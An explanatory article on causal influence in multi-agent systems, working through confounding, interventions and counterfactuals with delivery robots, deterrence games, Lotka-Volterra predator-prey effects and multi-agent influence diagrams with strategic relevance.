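# Causal influence among interacting agents in multi-agent systems

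## What it means for one agent to influence another

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in the same environment, such as delivery robots on a pavement, firms in a market, wolves and elk in a valley, or AI models that pass messages to each other. Each agent can change what the others observe, what they do and what they end up with. The study of causal influence among agents is about which of these changes one agent causes in another, and how large they are. It draws on causal modelling, which goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and owes much of its present form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and on game theory, which deals with agents who take one another's choices into account when making their own. The two fields developed mostly separately. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) built a formal framework for both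 kinds of reasoning at once because, in their view, none existed.

Some ordinary words have fixed meanings in this field. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions and would choose differently if its actions had different effects. An *action* is what the agent does at a given moment. A *state* is the condition of the environment, or of an agent in it, at that moment, such as a robot's position or the charge in its battery. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, given what it observes. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with, and the outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how good it is for the agent.

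### Two robots in the rain

Two delivery robots, A and B, work in different parts of a city. It rains on 30% of days, and on those days both drive slowly. On a dry day a robot drives slowly only if its battery is low, which happens to each robot on 10% of days, independently of the other robot and of the weather. B is therefore slow on 37% of all days, but on 83% of the days when A is slow, so A's speed is a good predictor of B's. If an engineer takes control of A and makes it drive slowly every day, B is still slow on 37% of days, because nothing A does affects B.

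The 83% comes from observing A and the 37% from intervening on A, that is, from setting its speed from outside. Pearl's notation keeps them apart:

P(B slow | A slow) = 0.83

P(B slow | do(A slow)) = 0.37

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates the same gap with umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain.

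Rain is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes the two robots' behaviour correlate without either influencing the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two quantities depend on each other statistically, then one causes the other or some third thing causes both. Statistics alone cannot settle which. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, the number of storks in a region and its human birth rate could correlate because storks bring babies, because babies attract storks, or because economic development drives both, and all three explanations can fit the same observations equally well. A longer log of robot speeds would not help. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives this as the reason why scale is not enough for causal learning. Knowledge of which causal explanations are plausible would help, as would a different kind of data, such as the results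 of the engineer's experiment.

Among agents, the confounder is often less visible than weather. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats unobserved strategic intent as a confounder in records of several agents' behaviour, because the same intent shapes both what the agents do and what happens next. For example, two footballers running a rehearsed move will look as if they are reacting to each other, even if neither looks at the other.

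### Graphs, equations and interventions

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly. The robots' graph is short:

A's speed ← rain → B's speed

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X changes Y for at least one setting of all the other variables. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the wetness of the road is added as a node between rain and speed, the rain may no longer have an arrow to either robot. A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly influence another, and the engineer tested this claim for the two robots.

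A *structural causal model* adds equations to the graph. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and of a noise term, which stands for everything else that bears on it:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The sign := marks a direction, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. The noise terms U are independent of each other. If they were not, Reichenbach's principle would imply a further common cause that the model had left out. For the robots, with battery charge in the role of noise, the equations are:

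A slow := rain, or A's battery low

B slow := rain, or B's battery low

The intervention do(A slow) replaces the first equation with "A slow := yes" and leaves the second unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow that points into A's speed. B's behaviour can be computed from the remaining model, which again gives 37%. Fixing a variable at one value is a *hard* intervention. A *soft* intervention changes the variable's function or noise instead. For an agent, this amounts to a change of policy, such as a software update that makes A slow down in fog as well as in rain.

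An agent's own action is usually not an intervention in this sense. When A slows down because of the rain, its action has its normal causes and is therefore evidence about the weather. An intervention has to come from outside those causes, though it need not come from a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as an exogenous causal process with "no essential connection with human action". Lange and Kording, by contrast, take causality to be fundamentally about agency, and they think that a limited agent does well to model its own actions *as if* they were autonomous, whatever produced them. That is reasonable advice for a robot deciding how fast to drive, but bad advice for someone reading the robots' log to find out what A did to B, because that reader would mistake the effect of the rain for the effect of A.

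Confounding and real influence can also occur together. Put B directly behind A on a narrow pavement, so that it cannot overtake:

B slow := A slow, or rain, or B's battery low

Now the graph has an arrow from A to B. Forcing A to go slowly makes B slow every day, and forcing A to go fast leaves B slow on 37% of days, so A's effect is 63 percentage points. In the log, B is slow on all the days when A is slow and on 10% of the days when A is fast. This gap of 90 points is larger than A's effect because, when A is not forced, it goes fast only in dry weather.

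The usual remedy is to compare like with like. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, work through a case in which a country's military strength affects both how explicit its threats are and whether an adversary attacks it. To find the effect of an explicit threat, they take the chance of attack after such a threat at each level of strength, and weight it by how common that level is:

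P(attack | do(explicit)) = Σ P(attack | explicit, strength) × P(strength)

The sum is over the values strong and weak. The same calculation for the robots would need data from rainy days when A drove fast, and the log contains none.

### What would have happened

On Tuesday both robots were slow, with B still stuck behind A. Would B have been slow that day if A had been fast? This is a *counterfactual* question, since it is about that particular Tuesday rather than days in general. Pearl's method for answering it has three steps, which Hammond and colleagues list as abduction, action and prediction.

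1. Update on what was seen. A was slow, so either it rained or A's battery was low, and the probability of rain rises from 30% to 81%. B's slowness adds no information, because B is always slow behind a slow A. The chance that B's own battery was low stays at 10%.
2. Intervene. Set A to fast and leave the other equations alone.
3. Predict. B is slow if it rained or if its battery was low, which has probability 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.10, or about 83%.

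A has a large effect on B in general. Forcing A to go fast on a randomly chosen day leaves B slow only 37% of the time. On Tuesday, however, B would very probably have been slow even if A had gone fast, and a dispute about who caused that day's late parcel would depend on this fact rather than on A's general effect.

A counterfactual calculation carries the noise over from the actual case to the imagined one, so it needs the structural equations. A graph with probabilities attached is enough to calculate the effects of interventions, but not to answer counterfactuals. The right equations are harder to determine when agents randomise. Hammond and colleagues note that infinitely many deterministic functions of the noise can produce the same randomised policy, and that the answer to a counterfactual can depend on which function is the true one.

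### Choosing in view of other agents

So far B has responded to A as a mechanism would. We need a further idea to analyze two agents who each try to do well and know that the other does too. Vonk and colleagues describe a standoff in which a deterrer threatens to retaliate if attacked. The adversary chooses whether to attack or refrain without knowing whether the deterrer will follow through or is bluffing. In each cell the deterrer's utility comes first and the adversary's second.

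| | Adversary attacks | Adversary refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrer follows through** | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| **Deterrer bluffs** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *best response* is a policy that gives an agent the highest possible expected utility given the other agents' policies. If the deterrer bluffs, the adversary's best response is to attack, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 0. If the deterrer follows through, the adversary's best response is to refrain, which gives it −1 instead of −1000. The deterrer's best response is to bluff if the adversary attacks and to follow through if the adversary refrains. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies that are all best responses to each other, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. This game has two Nash equilibria, not counting those with randomised policies. In one, the deterrer follows through and the adversary refrains. In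 the other, the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks.

Policies can fit together in this way without any action influencing another. In a second version of the standoff, the deterrer is strong or weak with equal probability and chooses between an explicit and a vague threat. Vonk and colleagues describe one equilibrium in which the deterrer is explicit when strong and vague when weak, and the adversary attacks only a weak deterrer, whatever the threat. An observer would see that explicit threats are never followed by attacks and that the deterrer gets a utility of 1 when it makes them. But if allies forced the deterrer to always be explicit, the adversary would still attack whenever it was weak. The deterrer would get 1 when strong and −1 when weak, for an average of 0. Explicit threats coincide with the absence of attacks because the deterrer's strength determines both, and the threat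 itself has no effect on the adversary.

### Three targets of influence

*Agent A influences agent B if intervening on A's action or policy changes B's states, actions or outcomes.* Since noise is always present, "changes" means that, for some pair of actions a and a′, the probability distribution of B's states, actions or outcomes under do(A = a) differs from the one under do(A = a′).

States, actions and outcomes often change in sequence. When A stops across the pavement, B is stuck (a state), B turns back and takes another street (an action), and B's parcel arrives late (an outcome). But an outcome can also change without any change in state or action. In the first standoff, there is an equilibrium in which the deterrer bluffs and the adversary attacks. If an intervention makes the deterrer follow through once the adversary has settled on its policy, the adversary still attacks, and a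 game with one simultaneous move has no intermediate state to alter, yet the adversary's utility drops from 1 to −1000. The deterrer has no influence on the adversary's actions here but a very large influence on its outcome, so a statement that one agent does or does not influence another is incomplete unless it specifies influence on what.

The definition must also allow A to be a group. If two robots are parked in the same doorway, moving only one still leaves B shut out, so testing one robot at a time would find no influence from either. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls this *coupled influence*, where a group reduces another agent's feasible actions but no member does so alone.

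### Why agents complicate matters

When agents act repeatedly, a changed action becomes part of the history on which everyone's later choices depend, so its consequences need to be followed through those choices. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in experiments where language models play games with each other, an intervention that alters a single output without regenerating the later play may miss the effect on the system. A causal graph can represent this dependence, as well as feedback such as that between predators and prey, if it has a separate node for each variable at each moment.

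The other complication is that every calculation above replaced one equation and assumed the rest would stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues call this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms, and trace early work on it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Their example is the temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls the same property autonomy, meaning that interventions elsewhere in a system do not affect a mechanism's internal workings.

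A policy is also a mechanism, since it maps what an agent observes to what it does. But an agent chooses its policy based on the other agents' policies. If the deterrer publicly commits to following through before the adversary has decided anything, the adversary's best response switches from attacking to refraining, even though nobody has intervened on the adversary, and it receives a payoff of −1. When the same change came too late for the adversary to adapt, its payoff was −1000. Hammond and colleagues conclude that game-theoretic models violate the assumption of independent mechanisms.

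The deterrer's best policy also depends on the adversary's, so the dependence forms a loop. A model with such a loop may have several solutions or none. In the standoff, the adversary attacks in one equilibrium but not in the other, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. Hammond and colleagues therefore let a causal question about a game have a set of answers, one for each equilibrium that is still possible after the intervention.

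## Predators and prey: direct and total effects

Unlike the deterrer and the adversary, predators and prey form a causal loop without reasoning about each other. Predators reduce the number of prey, and the number of prey limits how many predators can survive. In the standard model, an intervention on one species doesn't change the other's mechanism, so the methods used for the two robots still apply. The results can still be surprising, because a change to one species affects the other, which in turn affects the first.

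### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the model separately in the 1920s. With x for the number of prey, y for the number of predators and a limit on how far the prey can multiply, it consists of two equations:

x′ = x(r − ax − by)

y′ = y(cx − m)

Here x′ is the rate at which the number of prey changes, and the bracket after x is the growth rate per animal. With plenty of food and no predators, that growth rate would be r. Each prey animal lowers it by a through crowding, so prey living alone would level off at r/a. Each predator lowers it by b, so the total loss to predators is bxy, which assumes that the two species meet in proportion to the product of their numbers. Volterra called this the method of encounters, as Ginoux (2018) recounts in *The Paradox of Vito Volterra's Predator-Prey Model*. In the second equation, predators with nothing to eat die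 at rate m, and each prey animal raises the predators' growth rate by c.

At an equilibrium neither number changes, so if both species are present, both brackets are zero. The predators' bracket gives x* = m/c, and the prey's bracket then gives y* = (r − ax*)/b. If r = 1, a = 0.01, b = 0.1, c = 0.01 and m = 0.2, with time in years, then x* = 0.2/0.01 = 20 prey and y* = (1 − 0.2)/0.1 = 8 predators. From any other starting point with both species present, the numbers oscillate around these values and eventually settle on them. Without the crowding term, as in Volterra's first version, they oscillate forever.

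The equilibrium number of prey depends only on m and c, which describe the predators. The predators just replace their losses when there are twenty prey. With more prey, the predators multiply and eat the surplus, and with fewer, they decline until the prey recover.

### Removing prey

Suppose hunters start removing prey at a rate of 0.2, so r falls from 1 to 0.8. The effect depends on whether the predators can respond.

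In the first case, the number of predators is held at 8. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, describe how someone could do this with wolves by monitoring their number very precisely, killing any excess and bringing in replacements from a reservoir. With 8 predators, the growth rate per prey animal is 0.8 − 0.01x − 0.8 = −0.01x, where x is the number of prey. This rate is negative however few prey there are, so the prey dwindle to 0.

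If the predators can also adjust, the prey return to 20, because the predators' own equation has not changed and they still need 20 prey to replace their losses. The predators fall to (0.8 − 0.2)/0.1 = 6. At 20 prey, each predator eats 2 prey a year and the prey population produces a yearly surplus of 16, which used to feed 8 predators. The hunters now take 4 of the 16, and the other 12 feed 6 predators.

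The *direct effect* of an intervention is the change it makes while everything else stays fixed, which here is a loss of 20 prey. The *total effect* is the change after everything else has adjusted, which is 0 for the prey and −2 for the predators. The prey recover because their initial loss reduces the number of predators, which allows the prey to increase again. Comparing the prey count before the hunting with the count decades later would therefore show no difference despite the strong influence, whereas the robots' log contained a strong correlation without any influence between them.

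Both effects describe responses to a sustained disturbance, which ecologists call a *press*. A brief disturbance, or *pulse*, changes the population sizes once but does not change the equations. If a hard winter kills half the prey, the predators go hungry and decline, the prey recover, and the populations fluctuate before returning to 20 and 8. In a model with a single stable equilibrium, a pulse can have large short-term effects but no long-term effect.

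### Volterra's principle

Suppose instead that a fishing net catches both species at a rate of 0.1. Then r falls to 0.9 and m rises to 0.3. The prey increase to 0.3/0.01 = 30, and the predators fall to (0.9 − 0.3)/0.1 = 6. The prey increase even though the net kills some of them, because predators that also die in nets need more food to replace their losses. Under *Volterra's principle*, removing both species in proportion to their numbers raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. An insecticide that kills both a pest and the insects that eat it can increase the pest in the same way.

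The principle grew out of a finding by Volterra's son-in-law, the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona, that sharks and their relatives made up a larger share of the catch in three Adriatic ports during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Volterra (1928) reported in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* that the law agreed with the statistics. The mathematics has held up better than this evidence. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) notes that the fishery findings were challenged on statistical grounds as early as 1927. War also affects the sea in ways other than reducing fishing, and these could have changed the catch.

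The same paper proves that the ratio of predators to prey falls in a broad class of models. The result holds if prey do not breed faster when there are more of them, and each predator catches more when prey are plentiful. The principle can fail if prey breed faster in larger numbers, which is plausible while a population is small. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) also found the principle in simulations of individual animals.

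Volterra stated the principle for averages because the populations in the original model never settle, but their averages equal the equilibrium numbers. A population's growth rate per animal is the rate of change of the logarithm of its size. Over a full cycle this logarithm returns to its starting value, so the growth rate averages zero. Since the rate is linear in x and y, the average numbers satisfy the same equations as the equilibrium. In *Mutual Linearity in Nonlinear Population Dynamics*, Liang (2026) applies this argument to communities of many species, including ones that fluctuate chaotically. The argument does not cover predators that can become full, because their effect on the prey is no longer linear. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* notes that populations in such a model may cycle around an equilibrium that differs from their average numbers.

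### From pairwise interactions to long-run effects

With more than two species, matrices are more practical than reasoning through each case. The *interaction matrix* A contains the direct effects. Each entry is how much one more animal of the column's species changes the per-animal growth rate of the row's species.

| | One more prey animal | One more predator |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth rate of prey** | −0.01 | −0.1 |
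| **Growth rate of predators** | 0.01 | 0 |

At equilibrium, these effects, multiplied by the numbers of animals, cancel the species' basic growth rates of 1 and −0.2. Solving for the numbers requires inverting the matrix, and the negative of the inverse, B = −A⁻¹, contains the total effects. Each entry of B is the long-run change in the row species' numbers per unit of sustained change in the column species' growth rate.

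| | Press on prey | Press on predators |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of prey** | 0 | −100 |
| **Number of predators** | 10 | 10 |

The hunters change the prey's growth rate by −0.2, so the number of prey changes by 0 × −0.2 = 0 and the number of predators by 10 × −0.2 = −2, as before. The net applies a press of −0.1 to each species, and the effects of the two presses add up. The press on the prey reduces the number of predators by one, and the press on the predators reduces it by one more and adds 10 prey.

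The matrices of direct and total effects have zeros in different places. An extra predator has no direct effect on the predators' growth rate, but a press on predators changes their number. A press on prey does not change the number of prey, even though prey crowd each other directly. Each entry of B combines every path from one species to another, including paths that go around the loop, so it cannot be read from individual arrows in the graph.

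The direct effect of hunting can still be calculated from B. A press of +1 on the prey would add 10 predators. A press of −1 on the predators would cancel that increase and add 100 prey. With predators held fixed, the prey therefore change by 100 per unit of press instead of 0, so hunting at rate 0.2 reduces their number by 20.

In equations of the Lotka-Volterra type, as Liang shows, these calculations are exact for a press of any size until a species dies out. In the example, the predators die out when hunters remove prey at a rate of 0.8, which leaves no surplus for them. Up to that rate, hunting has no long-run effect on the number of prey. Above it, with the predators gone, each further increase of 0.01 reduces the number of prey by one, which is the same as the direct effect. In models where interactions are not linear, ecologists can invert a similar matrix of the interactions close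 to equilibrium, but according to *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (2013), this approximation holds only for reasonably small disturbances.

Liang's main result is that any change to the predators' own equation, even one that alters more than their growth rate, affects the other species as a press of some size on the predators would. For example, holding the predators at 7 gives 30 prey, and removing predators at a rate of 0.1 also gives 7 predators and 30 prey. As long as no species is lost or added, researchers can therefore measure the equilibrium before and after one change to a species and work out how the others would shift relative to one another under any other change to it, without estimating the interaction matrix.

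### The loop unrolled in time

A graph with one node per species has an arrow in each direction, so the prey seem to be a cause of themselves. The cycle disappears if every year has its own pair of nodes:

prey in year t + 1 ← prey in year t, predators in year t

predators in year t + 1 ← predators in year t, prey in year t

All arrows now point forward in time, so the graph is *acyclic*, meaning no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Each step adds one year's growth, so next year's prey population is x + x(r − ax − by) and next year's predator population is y + y(cx − m). This approximation is cruder than the continuous equations but has the same equilibrium. The table shows the populations after hunting starts in year 0.

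| Year | Prey, predators held at 8 | Prey, predators free | Predators, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 21.4 | 4.6 |
| Long run | 0 | 20 | 6 |

For the first two years, the number of prey is the same whether or not the predators can respond. The columns separate in year 3 because the feedback runs from prey in year 1 to predators in year 2 to prey in year 3. Holding the predators at 8 is an intervention on every predator node in the graph, so it cuts this path wherever it occurs. The table also shows that the effect of hunting depends on when it is measured. When the predators can respond, hunting lowers the number of prey by about eight after four years, raises it by about one after ten, and has no effect in the long run.

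A model of the equilibrium alone leaves all of this out. Mooij and colleagues show when such a model is still a valid causal model, with loops in its graph, and note that it doesn't capture how fast the system converges. If the predators bred and died ten times as fast (c = 0.1 and m = 2), the equilibrium would still be 20 and 8, and hunting would still move it to 20 and 6. But each swing on the way would take about 6 years instead of 19.

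An equilibrium model can also leave unclear which equation belongs to which species. With x prey and y predators, the prey's equation is 1 − 0.01x − 0.1y = 0 and the predators' is 0.01x − 0.2 = 0, even though the latter does not contain y. If the predators are held at 9, the correct calculation replaces the predators' equation with y = 9, and the prey's equation then gives 10 prey. Someone who saw the two equations without labels might replace the first instead, because it is the only one that contains y, and wrongly predict that the prey stay at 20. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation.

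Some interventions have no equilibrium to model. Holding the prey at 21 makes the predators in these equations multiply without limit, and holding the prey at 19 makes them die out. Other interventions keep changing, such as a fishing season that opens and closes every year. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to interventions that vary over time, so that the effect is a lasting pattern of change instead of a fixed number.

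### Animals that do not choose

The predator and prey populations in the equations influence each other in the full causal sense, but they are not agents as defined earlier. An agent would choose differently if its actions had different effects, whereas these predators hunt in the same way whether prey are plentiful or nearly gone, and whether or not people are shooting predators. Volterra assumed that all individuals of a species are alike, and used fixed coefficients to represent how well the prey defend themselves and how well the predators attack. *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas, 2020) lists limitless appetite as another simplification.

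The predictions fail when an intervention changes behaviour, because the equations have no term for such a change. If prey that meet fewer predators begin to graze in the open, they become easier to catch, b and c both rise, and the calculated 20 prey and 6 predators are wrong. Modelling predators and prey that choose strategies requires game theory, but it is simpler to simulate individual animals and give them different rules.

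Fioretti (2020), in *The Less Intelligent the Elements, the More Intelligent the Whole*, ran a well-known simulation of wolves and sheep, starting from 50 wolves and 100 sheep. In 1,000 runs of the basic version, both species survived in 0.3%, both died out in 41%, and only the sheep survived in 58.7%. This fragility arises partly because the sheep's food is unlimited, so the simulation has no equivalent of the crowding term. To get stable cycles, the simulation's original developers had to add a renewable food source for the sheep.

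Fioretti then changed the rules for the wolves only, for the sheep only, and for both. The table gives the share of runs in which both species survived.

| Rule | Wolves follow it | Sheep follow it | Both follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breed in proportion to the other species' share of the animals | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop breeding when your species outnumbers the other | 96.7% | 0.1% | 77.1% |
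| Extrapolate: breed according to the recent change in the other species' numbers | 91.6% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Foresee extinction and die at once | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each cell shows the result of changing a policy while keeping the rest of the simulation the same, so the differences from 0.3% are causal effects within the simulation. The effect of a rule depends heavily on which species follows it. Wolves that stop breeding in time protect their own food supply, but sheep that do the same nearly always end up as the only species. The effects of the two species' rules also do not add up, unlike those of two presses. When only the sheep extrapolate, both species nearly always vanish. When the wolves extrapolate as well, the two species usually survive together, but both populations explode, which happens under neither rule alone. In the surviving runs, the wolves grew from 50 to an average of almost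 50,000 within 300 steps.

Fioretti concludes that simple individuals generally produce better collective results, with extrapolation as the exception. The table only partly supports this, because the most successful rule requires wolves to understand the system they live in and agree on restraint. Foresight fails almost directly because of how Fioretti defined it, since animals that foresee extinction kill themselves. The result for extrapolating wolves also depends on how far back they look. When Fioretti extended this from five steps to seven, survival of both species fell to 54.3%. Most importantly, Fioretti assigned the rules, so the simulation does not test whether a wolf would choose to give up its own offspring for the common good.

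In the simulation by Yamada and colleagues, the animals learn their policies. Predators receive a reward for catching prey, and prey receive a penalty for being caught. Animals that moved at random produced irregular cycles with high peaks, and the prey were often close to extinction for long periods. Trained animals produced regular cycles with much lower peaks. With a different set of trained networks, the cycles stopped after about 10,000 steps and both populations held steady. Coexistence is unsurprising because the simulation adds new animals of both species at every step. But the two trained versions had the same rules for birth and hunger and differed only in what the animals had learned. How strongly one population affects the other therefore depends on the animals' policies, whereas in the Lotka-Volterra equations it is a constant.

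## Drawing several agents in one influence diagram

When animals choose what to do, their effect on each other depends on their policies, which depend on what they know and want. A *multi-agent influence diagram* shows all of this in one graph, along with the chance events that no agent controls.

### From one decision-maker to several

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s to represent one person's decision under uncertainty. The decision trees they already had branch at every choice and every chance event, so a tree for a problem with twenty yes-or-no variables can have over a million endings. An influence diagram of the same problem has one node for each variable.

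Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several agents to find equilibria in games that were too large for existing methods. The idea had been around since at least 1986 but had attracted little work. In the journal version, published under the same title, Koller and Milch (2003) start from the complaint that the usual representations "obscure much of the structure of real-world games".

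The arrows in these diagrams had to give correct probabilities but did not have to represent cause and effect. Causal influence diagrams developed separately, mostly for single decision-makers. By 2019, AI safety researchers were using them to study agents' incentives. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents the main proposals for building safe AI in one notation to make their assumptions easier to compare. Some of these proposals involve more than one agent. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a human judge decides which system gets the reward.

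*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) added more of the standard tools for solving games, as well as open-source software. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues combined the causal and multi-agent work in a framework built around the *causal game*, a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows represent cause and effect.

### Nodes and arrows

A *chance node* stands for something that no agent chooses, such as the weather. The modeller gives each of its values a probability, which may depend on the node's *parents* (the nodes with arrows into it). A *decision node* stands for one choice by a named agent, and it has no probabilities until that agent adopts a policy. A *utility node* is a number that a named agent wants to be high. Its parents determine its value, and no arrows leave it. An agent with several utility nodes cares about their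 sum. Diagrams usually show chance nodes as ovals, decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds, with a colour for each agent. The modeller has to decide which parts of the system count as agents, and the answer is not always obvious.

An arrow into a chance node or a utility node represents an effect. An arrow into a decision node represents information, meaning that the agent knows the parent's value when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues draw these information arrows as dotted lines. They show possible influences, because the information affects the decision only if the agent's policy uses it. For example, rain makes a pavement slippery whatever anyone decides, but a slippery pavement slows down a robot that can see it only if the robot's policy takes slipperiness into account. If there is no information arrow from a variable to a decision, no policy can respond directly to that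 variable, because the agent doesn't know its value.

An action can have both kinds of arrow. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, one of the proposals Everitt and colleagues include, a human and a robot pursue the same goal, but only the human knows what it is. Each human action has an effect arrow to the environment's next state and an information arrow to one of the robot's decisions. A human who starts peeling carrots changes the state of the kitchen and gives the robot evidence about what is for dinner.

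Once every agent has a policy, the decision nodes have probabilities too, and the diagram becomes an ordinary probabilistic model. The probability of a complete course of events has one factor for each node:

P(all values) = Π P(node | parents) × Π policy(choice | what the agent knows)

The left product covers the chance and utility nodes, and the right one covers the decisions. These probabilities determine the expected utilities, which determine the best responses and Nash equilibria.

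A causal game must also correctly predict the effects of interventions, whatever policies the agents adopt. A diagram with an arrow from open umbrellas to rain can have correct probabilities, but it can't be a causal game because it implies that opening umbrellas changes the chance of rain.

### A game with two patches

Suppose some prey choose between patch A, which has 3 units of food, and patch B, which has 1. At the same time, a predator picks a patch to search. If they meet, the prey lose 4 and the predator gains 4. In each cell, the prey's utility comes first.

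| | Predator picks A | Predator picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prey pick A** | −1, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Prey pick B** | 1, 0 | −3, 4 |

The diagram has two decision nodes, two utility nodes and four arrows:

prey's patch → prey's utility ← predator's patch

prey's patch → predator's utility ← predator's patch

No arrow connects the decisions, because neither side sees the other's choice. The prey's utility function includes the amounts of food.

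In equilibrium, neither side can always choose the same patch. If both pick A, the prey would do better in B. If the prey move to B, the predator would do better there too, and the prey would then prefer A. So both sides have to randomise. If the predator picks A with probability q, the prey's expected payoff is 3 − 4q in A and 1 − 4(1 − q) in B. These are equal when q = 3/4. For any other q, one patch would be better for the prey, so they would always go there, and the predator would do best to always go there too. Similarly, if the prey pick A with probability p, the predator's expected payoff is 4p in A and 4(1 − p) in B, which are equal when p = 1/2. In equilibrium, the prey therefore choose A half the time and the predator chooses it three quarters of the time.

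If the food in A rises from 3 to 4, the prey's two options are equally good when 4 − 4q = 1 − 4(1 − q), so q rises to 7/8. The predator's condition doesn't contain the amount of food, so p stays at 1/2. The extra food therefore changes only the predator's policy, even though only the prey eat it. Similarly, when hunters removed prey in the Lotka-Volterra equations, only the number of predators changed in the long run. In both models, each species' equation determines what the other species does.

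The two sides' policies depend on each other, but neither action causes the other. If someone forces the prey into A, the predator still picks A three quarters of the time. The two choices don't correlate either, since each side randomises independently, so a log of a thousand rounds wouldn't show that the two sides take any account of each other. Yet if the prey switched to a policy of always choosing A, the predator's best policy would be to always choose A as well.

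### Strategic relevance

Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence *strategic relevance*. One agent's policy is strategically relevant to another's if changing the first agent's policy, and nobody else's, can change which choice is best for the second agent given what it observes. The prey's best choice is B if the predator always picks A, and A if the predator always picks B. The predator's policy is therefore relevant to the prey's, and by the same reasoning the prey's policy is relevant to the predator's.

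In the patch game, policies are relevant to each other although neither action influences the other. The reverse can happen too, as in an example by Koller and Milch. Alice is thinking of building a patio, but her neighbour Bob's tree blocks her view of the ocean. She can secretly poison the tree. Bob can't see whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

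If Alice poisons the tree, Bob becomes more likely to see a sick tree and call the doctor, so her action can influence his. But Bob doesn't need to know her policy, because the tree's chance of survival depends on whether it is sick and whether a doctor treats it, not on why it got sick. Bob's policy is relevant to Alice, though, because poisoning the tree is less attractive if Bob calls a doctor at the first sign of sickness.

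### Testing for relevance on the graph

Comparing policies one by one is impractical in a large game. Koller and Milch devised a test, *s-reachability*, that needs only the graph. It uses *d-separation*, a rule for telling whether learning about one variable can change what we expect of another, given what we already know.

*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) explains the rule with an example from Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery. Applying the rule means tracing every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checking each node along the way.

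- In a *chain*, such as rain → wet → slippery, knowing the middle node closes the path. Once you know the pavement is wet, hearing that it rained tells you nothing more about how slippery it is.
- In a *fork*, such as sprinkler ← season → rain, knowing the middle node also closes the path. Once you know the season, the sprinkler is no longer evidence about rain.
- In a *collider*, such as sprinkler → wet ← rain, the path is closed at first, and knowing the middle node or one of its effects opens it. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, rain becomes more likely.

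A single closed node closes a path. If all paths between two variables are closed, the variables are d-separated, and learning about one does not help predict the other.

The test for whether B's policy is relevant to a decision by A has four steps.

1. Add a node for B's policy, with a single arrow into B's decision.
2. Treat A's decision, and everything A observes when making it, as known.
3. Find A's utility nodes that are downstream of A's decision. A can't affect the others, so they don't matter for the choice.
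4. Look for an open path from B's policy to any of those utility nodes. If there is none, B's policy is not relevant to A's decision.

In the patch game, the path from the predator's policy to the prey's utility is a chain:

predator's policy → predator's patch → prey's utility

The prey don't know the predator's patch, so the path is open. In the tree example, a path runs from Alice's policy on poisoning to the tree's sickness and then to its death, which matters to Bob. Bob observes the sickness, so this path is closed, and no other path is open.

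An agent who sees another's action may still need to know the policy behind it, as Koller and Milch show with a simple card game. The first player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees the bet but not the card, and then also decides whether to bet. Both players' utilities depend on the card.

first player's policy → first player's bet ← card → second player's utility

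The bet is a collider, and the second player has seen it, so the path through it is open. A bet is strong evidence of a high card if the first player bets only on high cards, but it is no evidence if they always bet.

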